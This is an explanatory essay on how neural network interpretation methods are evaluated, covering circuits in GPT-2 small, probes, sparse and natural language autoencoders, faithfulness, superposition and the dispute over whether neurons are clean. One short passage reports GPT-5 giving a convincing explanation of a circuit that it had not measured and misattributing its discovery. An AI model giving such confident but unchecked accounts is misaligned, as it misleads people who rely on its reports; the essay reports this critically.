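# Evaluating Neural Network Interpretation Methods, and the Limits Set by Deep Learning Theory

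## What interpretation methods do and why they are hard to check

Interpretation methods are techniques for explaining why a neural network produces a given output. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image recognition and most of what people now call AI, learn from data, so there is no written set of rules that explains what they do. Some interpretation methods score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the output. Others are used to work out what the numbers inside the network represent, or what a particular component does. AI companies have started to use the results in safety checks. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic applied one such method to its language model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It is often hard to tell whether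 an explanation is right, because there is usually no independent record of the correct answer.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations on a given input form a vector, which is a list of numbers or, equivalently, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

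A language model is a network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers and keeps a vector of 768 numbers for each token in the text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", it should score "Mary" highest. Sentences like this became a standard test after *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained much of how GPT-2 small handles them. The apple example comes from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026). Wang and colleagues found that across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, so the model has a real ability to be explained.

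Nobody put that ability in by hand. Training starts from random weights and a large body of text. A formula called the loss measures how badly the network predicts each next word, and calculus gives the gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The training program then shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the set of all the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. Training repeats this update many times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, none of which contains an instruction about people's names. If GPT-2 small discards a name that it has already seen twice, it does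 so because weights that produce this behaviour happened to lower the loss.

### The main families of method

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its importance to the output. A common version uses the same calculus as training, but to calculate how the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. On the apple sentence, it might give high scores to "Mary" and the second "John". Those scores would show which words mattered but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not what the network did with them.

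A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property, such as whether the current name has appeared before, from a layer's activations on many sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but it may play no part in the network's behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

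Activation patching directly tests whether a network uses a given activation. The researcher overwrites the activation, most often with the value it takes on a different input, and measures how the output changes. Wang and colleagues did this with the attention heads in GPT-2 small. These components carry information from one word's position to another's, and each layer has 12. The researchers ran the network on a Mary-and-John sentence, replaced a head's activations with those from the same sentence with three unrelated names, and measured the gap between the scores of the two original names. In the intact network that gap averages 3.56, and a gap of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. Heads whose replacement shrank the gap sharply were candidates for a circuit, meaning a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour.

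The resulting circuit has 26 heads and amounts to a short procedure: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Some heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. Others use that signal to steer a third group, the "name movers", away from "John". The name movers then copy "Mary" to the output.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to address the problem that many single units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. (A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often taken to be a direction in activation space, though the field has no agreed formal definition.) A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination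 of a few items from a large dictionary, in the hope that each item corresponds to one feature. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) applied the technique to the Mary-and-John task and found a circuit that agreed closely with the one made of attention heads. It also found, as earlier work had not, that when the sentence opens "When John and Mary", a feature for the name after "and" guides the name movers to the answer, Mary. When the sentence opens "When Mary and John", that feature doesn't point to Mary, so the network must use another mechanism.

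The newest family of methods describes activations in words. In a natural language autoencoder, the method Anthropic used on Opus 4.6, one language model (the verbaliser) writes a description of an activation vector, and another (the reconstructor) tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. At the final "to" of the apple sentence, the verbaliser might write that Mary is the likely recipient. Such descriptions are far easier to read than a list of heads or dictionary items, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

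### Plausible and faithful explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that are easily confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people gets good at writing what a person would say, but nothing in its training makes those explanations match the computation they are supposed to describe. Jacovi and Goldberg thought an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because people will act on it.

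*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives an example from the Mary-and-John task. It reproduces a fluent, well-organised answer in which GPT-5 explains how GPT-2 small picks the right name. The answer describes name movers, the heads that suppress "John", and how they fit together step by step. Much of this agrees with the published circuit, but GPT-5 was reciting the literature and had measured nothing. (It also credits the discovery to Anthropic, when Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research.) If someone had retrained the network so that different heads performed the task, the same answer would have been wrong but just as convincing.

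Researchers can run a practical version of that thought experiment by replacing the network's weights with random ones. If a method still gives the same output, it explains nothing about the network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this point from earlier experiments on image explanations. The paper also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right because an account can get the main step correct and miss the rest.

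Descriptions in words raise a similar concern, known as text inversion, that the verbaliser might only restate the passage the network is processing and reveal nothing about the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a check on this using model organisms, which are language models that researchers train to have a known unusual behaviour. Each one hints at a secret word but never says it. Three organisms built from the same base model received identical text, and the verbaliser had not been retrained for any of them. It still gave three different answers, so it could not have been only restating the text.

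Much of the work on circuits uses "faithfulness" in a weaker sense. Wang and colleagues called a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole network. To measure this, they ablated the heads outside the circuit by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit alone kept 87% of the score gap. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this behavioural faithfulness, and reserves "explanatory faithfulness" for an account whose steps match the network's own.

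When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of the copying took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full network most differently, and the two still differed by up to 3.09, compared with an original gap of 3.56. A circuit can therefore reproduce most of a network's behaviour and still leave out things the network can do. Matching outputs is evidence that a circuit is faithful in the strict sense, but it is fairly weak evidence when the network has backup heads.

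### Scoring without an answer key

Checking an image classifier is simple in principle. Researchers label photographs "cat" or "dog" and count how often the classifier agrees. Checking an explanation the same way would require a label for why the network answered as it did. Such an independently known correct answer is called ground truth, and it usually does not exist for explanations of an ordinary trained network.

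Researchers have known for years that interpretations are hard to check. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) called the ground truth of faithfulness an open question and advised researchers not to claim faithfulness until it was settled. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that they still generally lacked ground truth for the information in an activation. Barez and colleagues find that researchers often validate methods by whether the results look plausible, even though plausible results can mislead. They rank evaluation among the field's most pressing problems.

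Interpretations are hard to check even though a network's internals are fully observable. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) emphasizes that researchers can record every weight and activation, and that the obstacle to understanding is complexity rather than hidden information. An explanation has to be far shorter than that record and use terms a person can work with. The record does not show which short description is correct, and several incompatible ones may fit the same evidence. This problem is called identifiability.

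So researchers work with substitutes. One is to build a test network whose workings they know, at least in part. The secret-word models are of this kind, and they make scoring easy. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, show a verbaliser's description to another language model, allow it three guesses, and check whether the secret word is among them. But the builders know only which word they trained the model to hide, not how the weights store it, so a correct guess confirms the content of a description without showing the mechanism.

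Indirect metrics take less work, since they need no special network. They measure something that a good explanation should achieve, such as letting the reconstructor rebuild the activation. But the reconstruction score does not simply track whether an explanation is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two verbalisers trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. One started from sensible guesses about what the model might be representing, and the other from deliberate falsehoods. After training, their reconstruction scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet 99.3% of the second verbaliser's statements were untrue of the text, and only 7.6% of the first's were true. Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, with 64% of its broad claims about a text's theme holding up, but its reconstruction score is lower,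 at 0.61.

The remaining substitute is practical usefulness, meaning whether the explanation helps someone do something they could not otherwise do. Wang and colleagues tested this on a small scale. Their circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. This is good evidence that their account is at least partly right. As they concede, though, someone could have found the trick without the circuit, given enough effort, and a useful explanation can still be wrong in its details. Bazzani and Mossing ask for more tests that resemble real audits but have a known answer, which would ease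 the problem but are hard to construct.

A theory of deep learning would help by predicting what a network with a given architecture should learn from a given dataset. Researchers could then check explanations against those predictions rather than only against human intuition. Simon and colleagues hope for such a theory, which they call learning mechanics. They also want to use it to state precisely, and where necessary challenge, the assumptions that interpretation methods now mostly take for granted, such as that features are directions in activation space or that a behaviour depends on a small subset of components.

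## Why deep networks resist explanation

A full record of a network's activations is easy to get but hard to use. A researcher could run GPT-2 small on the apple sentence and save the vector that each layer produces for each of the 14 tokens, about 129,000 numbers in total. The list would be exact, but nobody could tell from it why the model prefers "Mary". Researchers have proposed several sources of this difficulty, and one of them, superposition, became the subject of an open dispute in October 2026.

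### Size and nonlinearity

A network's size would be manageable if its parts acted independently. If each layer only multiplied and added, all the layers could be combined into a single table of weights, and the output would be a sum with a separate contribution from each input. The simple function that each unit applies to its total prevents this. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative totals with zero. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are each 0 or 1, outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The question of how much of the output came from a has no single answer, because a has no effect unless b is 1. A large language model has more than a million units of roughly this kind, arranged in dozens of layers.

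Nonlinearity also means that a direction in a network's activations can't be assumed to stand for one fixed concept. Researchers often steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, but a longer vector doesn't always mean more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for one task but, added together, steered for an unrelated one. Hewitt went looking for such vectors, so they may not be typical.

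### Functions and concepts that words do not fit

Even a small piece of a network may compute something with no short description. For example, a unit might memorise the exceptions to a spelling rule. The only accurate description might then be the list of exceptions, and any one-line label would be wrong for some inputs.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a neuron's behaviour short descriptions capture in one open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Neurons in a language model are usually the units in each layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to predict when the neurons would fire. The second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the activations token by token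 was harder. The simulations repaired 73% of the damage from removing a neuron, as a share of the most that such a test could repair, and this figure covers only strong activations. The shortfall may come from poor descriptions or from behaviour that no short description would capture, and the test can't separate the two.

A network may also use a concept that people do not have. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers defining a feature as a property that humans understand, but aims to allow for features that humans might not. For example, AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might learn to detect an important chemical structure that chemists would not recognise at first. The paper's preferred definition is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. The paper admits that this definition is slightly circular,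 and it is also hard to apply because nobody can inspect the sufficiently large network. A researcher who finds an unfamiliar concept will probably give it the nearest familiar name, and the resulting explanation may be plausible without being faithful to the network.

### Redundant pathways

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, backup heads compensated for most of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this kind of compensation the hydra effect in 2023. Stored facts are similarly robust. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was still readable even though it was spread across many of them.

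Redundancy makes the most natural test of what a component does, removing it and seeing what changes, unreliable. Suppose two pathways can each produce the right answer. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a researcher who removes components one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both would destroy the behaviour. An explanation that names only one pathway may fit the same evidence as one that names only the other.

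### Superposition in numbers

Superposition would make even a single layer hard to read. The simplest useful example stores three features in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use three colours, each with an arrow of length 1 in a plane:

red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The arrows are 120 degrees apart. We can compare two arrows with the dot product, which multiplies their matching coordinates and adds the results. For arrows of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here every pair has a dot product of −0.5.

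The layer stores a colour by scaling each arrow by the strength of its feature and adding the three arrows. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and applying a ReLU.

| Active features | Readings for red, green, blue | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Red at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red at 1, green at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
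| Red at 1, green at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is exact. With two equally strong features, each reads as half its true value. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads as zero. Three equally active features cancel out, so no method of reading the vector could distinguish them from an empty input. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a less obvious example of two inputs that produce the same vector: a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

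Whether the scheme helps therefore depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the others. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third produces an average squared error of p, while the triangle's is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The triangle's error is about 66 times smaller if each feature is on 1% of the time, but slightly larger if each is on half the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, does the same calculation for two features that share one dimension and reaches the same conclusion.

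Networks can learn such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, they stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon have a positive dot product of about 0.31, which a ReLU alone would let through, but a network can learn to subtract a small constant before the ReLU so that weak positive readings also become zero.

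The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions, but the need to recover which features are active sets a tighter limit. For features that are either on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that a ReLU readout can identify every combination of active features up to a size that grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions, if the directions are spread evenly enough. For nearly all random combinations, the limit is much higher, at around d/log n for n features.

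### The case that real networks do this

In the colour example, the two coordinates could be two neurons. The first neuron's activation would then depend on all three colours, with red raising it and green and blue lowering it. Superposition would therefore explain polysemantic neurons, and researchers had already found many of them. The most famous is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the standard reading, that the two features have nothing in common and just ended up on one neuron. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described a circuit in the same network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and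 Korean text.

The argument for superposition combines these observations with the mathematics. A language model could benefit from representing far more features than it has neurons, since its training text mentions countless people, places and idioms. Almost all of them are absent from any given sentence, and features this sparse can share dimensions with little interference. Small networks trained on sparse features do share dimensions, and large networks contain neurons that look as expected if they do the same. A researcher who accepts this argument has a good reason to train a sparse autoencoder to separate the features instead of labelling neurons.

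Even perfect knowledge of a network's features may not be enough to explain it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features must still interact through a vector with too few dimensions to give each its own. Because of this limit, two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected. A diagram of the connections between features would therefore contain many misleading ones.

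The argument is weakest in moving from small networks to large ones. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemanticity also does not prove superposition. If two features lie on separate neuron axes at right angles and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the features still do not overlap or outnumber the dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition.

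### Cammarata's objection

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, worked with Olah on the original circuits, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they had misread the evidence. In the new account, as summarised in the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to cats and cars. This is testable, because V shapes that belong to neither should also activate the neuron. Cammarata now writes that no later part of the network uses the combination of dog neurons that seemed to contain a car feature, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

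Cammarata blames much of the mess in InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. The original study found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. With architectural improvements like those in newer networks, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car. This is evidence against the idea that lack of room forces unrelated features together, since the small versions should then have been the most tangled. I find this experiment the most persuasive part of the essay because it varies network size, the supposed cause, although it concerns image networks and not language models.

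Most of the apparent jumble that remains is what Cammarata calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it adds offshoots to what it already responds to. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic. But a determined reader could find a story linking almost any two things. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which random directions showed coherent patterns about as often as trained neurons did. Watching neurons develop during training, as Cammarata did, provides better evidence than noticing a resemblance afterwards.

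In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. By contrast, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started reported in 2023 that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

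The two percentages don't measure progress on one scale, because the models, tools and criteria all differ. A neuron with one job when positive and another when negative would count as two clean poles. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% is approximate and varies with the layer, how far down into weak activations one looks, and what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool examined only earlier text, so it also attributed unrelated jobs to that neuron when the neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat". Cammarata describes the score as a broad indication and included it partly because early readers felt lost without a number.

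### Replies and further evidence

Some early reactions were dismissive. The same news report says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to and still understand very little about how a million of them produce an answer.

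Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed in November with a more careful study, which found that most neurons have a single role or one role that matters far more than the rest, and that some are genuinely polysemantic. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and routes each token to only a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

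*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons that had to be kept for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. So even if every neuron had a clear label, a full account of one predicted token could require hundreds of thousands of labels. In Goodfire's model, Tigges and colleagues had left untouched an expert that processes every token. Under their rule, the model keeps 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but about 18% of all its active neurons once that expert is included. None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine next.

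Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's view of neurons, but it also suggests that much of the disagreement depends on whether one examines a neuron's inputs or its outputs.

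I think a middle position is most likely to be right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. It has to carry information between all the layers, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Cammarata's evidence is mostly about neurons, so it would not rule out superposition in the residual stream.

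All the language models in these studies are open. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the results carry over to models with unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some will.

### Which unit an evaluation should score

If superposition is common among neurons, an evaluation should score labels for directions rather than for single neurons. An accurate label for "red" would score badly on the first neuron of the colour example, because that neuron also reacts to green and blue. The directions are usually the items in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, so the evaluation should also check that they belong to the network and are not products of the autoencoder. Low scores from simple probes need care too, because they can reflect the limits of the probe. Shi and colleagues show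 that when two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, a linear probe can never account for more than half of the variation in either, while a ReLU readout becomes almost perfect as the features become rare.

In Cammarata's view, the natural unit is the neuron, or each of its poles, and there is no second network to validate. Using neurons need not make explanations longer, either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. But evaluators have to set thresholds before seeing the results, deciding how weak an activation still counts and when two jobs count as one. Otherwise, they could get almost any share of clean neurons. The "John" neuron shows that they also need to score a label for what activates a neuron separately from a label for what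 it contributes.

On Linsefors's position, the units would be neurons inside the MLPs and directions in the residual stream. With either unit, an evaluator who tests only one strength could be misled, since Hewitt's experiments show that the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. While the dispute over units is open, the rules of a comparison should not assume one side's answer. Neuron labels and dictionary items can both be used to predict the same behaviour, such as which name GPT-2 small will choose after an intervention, and an evaluator can score those predictions without first deciding which units make up the network.

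## Stating a claim that can be tested

An evaluator can only score an explanation that makes predictions, and many explanations are too vague for that. For example, the claim that a component of a language model "detects sentiment" might mean that a researcher can tell from the component's activation whether a film review is positive. It might also mean that the component responds to sentiment and to little else, or that the model relies on the component when it judges a review. The claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another, so a researcher who doesn't say which one they mean can count almost any result as a success.

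### Turning a label into a claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model used in place of the network to answer certain questions about it. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. In a standard analysis, some brain regions seemed to respond, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests.

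The proposal requires three choices. The researcher decides which questions the explanation must answer and how much each one counts (written μ), which forms of explanation to permit (E), and how to measure error (D). Questions can concern ordinary inputs or what the network would do if someone overwrote an activation. The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn according to μ

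The best explanation is the permitted one with the lowest L. Probes and circuits both fit this scheme:

| Choice | Probe for sentiment | Circuit for the Mary-and-John task |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Film reviews labelled positive or negative | Sentences like the apple example |
| Questions and weights | What is the label, given the activations? Every review counts equally | What is the output when only the circuit's heads are left intact? Every sentence counts equally |
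| Permitted explanations | Linear classifiers that read one layer | Subsets of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads |
| Error | Share of reviews classified wrongly | Difference between the circuit's output and the whole network's |

Probing doesn't change the network, so testing whether the model relies on the component requires an intervention. A researcher could replace the component's activation on a positive review with its activation on a negative one and see whether the model's classification changes. A testable claim might be that this swap reverses the classification in at least 80% of pairs, while a swap between two reviews with the same sentiment but different subjects reverses it in under 5%. These thresholds are arbitrary, but setting them in advance means the claim can fail. It would fail if the first swap reversed the classification in only 30% of pairs, or if the second reversed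 it as often as the first.

The permitted forms of explanation matter too, because a low error can be easy to get. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any network can be written as a causal model with one variable, the network's own output. This model makes no errors but is useless as an explanation. The set of permitted explanations can also be too narrow. If a researcher compares only two circuits, readers need to know that the better one was tested against only one alternative. *Dead Salmons* acknowledges that its framework doesn't stop a researcher from choosing a task that suits a favoured explanation, but the framework does require the researcher to report the choice.

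### Four ways a claim can go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure. The examples here are simplified.

- Estimation error: the result owes too much to chance. A probe classifies 70% of one sample of 50 reviews correctly, and 54% of the next.
- Misspecification: even the best permitted explanation fits badly. A linear probe can't tell whether exactly one of two units is on, and gets at most three of the four combinations right.
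- Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well. Two heads each copy the right name, and a circuit with either one reproduces the behaviour.
- A measurement that does not match the claim: a probe can read sentiment from a layer, and the researcher reports that the network computes sentiment there.

Larger samples, error bars and corrections for multiple tests deal with estimation error. Researchers can reveal misspecification by reporting how much error remains under the best explanation they found. They can expose many mismatched claims by running the same analysis on a network with random weights, as the paper does with a randomised version of the language model BERT. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help with non-identifiability.

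An experiment can include a sensible control and still not support the claim it seems to support. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the margin, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant signal that the model depends on, and the experiment gave no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

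Researchers often leave out the assumptions that connect a measurement to a causal claim. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions. Five used a metric such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so in part. The sample was small and hand-picked. A second audit of 30 papers covered only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it is weak evidence of what the full papers disclose.

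Lin and Liu's list of assumptions is still useful. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. A similar assumption can fail, as in GPT-2 small, where backup heads take over when the name movers are disabled. Lin and Liu recommend that authors test at least one such assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it were false.

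### A worked example of non-identifiability

Suppose a unit computes y = min(1, a + b), and both inputs are 1. The sum is 2, but the output is capped at 1. How important is a?

Leave-one-out scoring sets one input to zero and records how far the output falls. Setting a to zero leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so a scores 0. By symmetry, b also scores 0, even though removing both inputs would reduce the output to 0. The gradient for each input is also 0, because a small change to either leaves the sum above the cap. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input and can therefore assign importance even where the gradient is zero.

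Integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method, also uses a reference, called the baseline. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance the input has moved:

score of a = (a − a₀) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂a) dt

Here a₀ is the baseline value of a, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, each input equals t along the line, so their sum is 2t. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line, where the sum is below the cap, and 0 after that. The average gradient is 0.5, so a and b score 0.5 each, and their scores add up to the output's full rise from 0 to 1. Adding a alone to the baseline would give yet another score, 1, because a by itself raises the output to 1.

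The question "How important is a?" is too vague to have a single correct score. Zero is correct if the question is whether the output would change without a, and 1 is correct if the question is whether a alone is enough. A score of 0.5 is a reasonable way to split the credit.

Circuits have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an equivalent case in which two internal components, a and b, each copy the same input x, which is 0 or 1, so the network outputs x. The output is still x if either component is set to zero and the other is kept. The circuit with only a, the circuit with only b, and the circuit with both are therefore all completely faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between a and b. Because swapping them doesn't change the network, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

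Overwriting single components does settle the question. The table gives the output of the network and of each circuit. Changing a component that a circuit leaves out has no effect on that circuit's output.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, a set to 1 | x = 0, b set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with a only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with b only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
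| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. This task isn't identifiable from the two ordinary inputs alone, so the researcher should report that all three circuits fit. Adding the interventions leaves only the circuit with both parts. Adding questions can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit, provided at least one permitted explanation answers every question exactly. The right interventions were obvious here because there were only two components, but in a large model nobody knows in advance where all the alternative pathways are.

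The example is a case of overdetermination, in which the network contains several causes that are each sufficient. Underspecification occurs when there is too little evidence to choose between several explanations, although the network may work in only one way. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. In its toy training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor, so two descriptions of the neuron fit the data perfectly. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would suggest that the model infers gender from profession, or it could be detecting men, which would not imply bias.

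*Dead Salmons* recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the permitted explanations, for example by limiting how flexible a probe can be. For overdetermination, it recommends asking more questions, usually with more targeted interventions. This pairing of problems and remedies isn't strict. A preference for simplicity wouldn't favour "doctor" over "man", but testing the neuron on a sentence about a female doctor could distinguish the two explanations.

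### Exhaustive searches of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to list candidate explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. The units of each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. The researchers also started instead from two candidate algorithms, searched for places where the network could be running them, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

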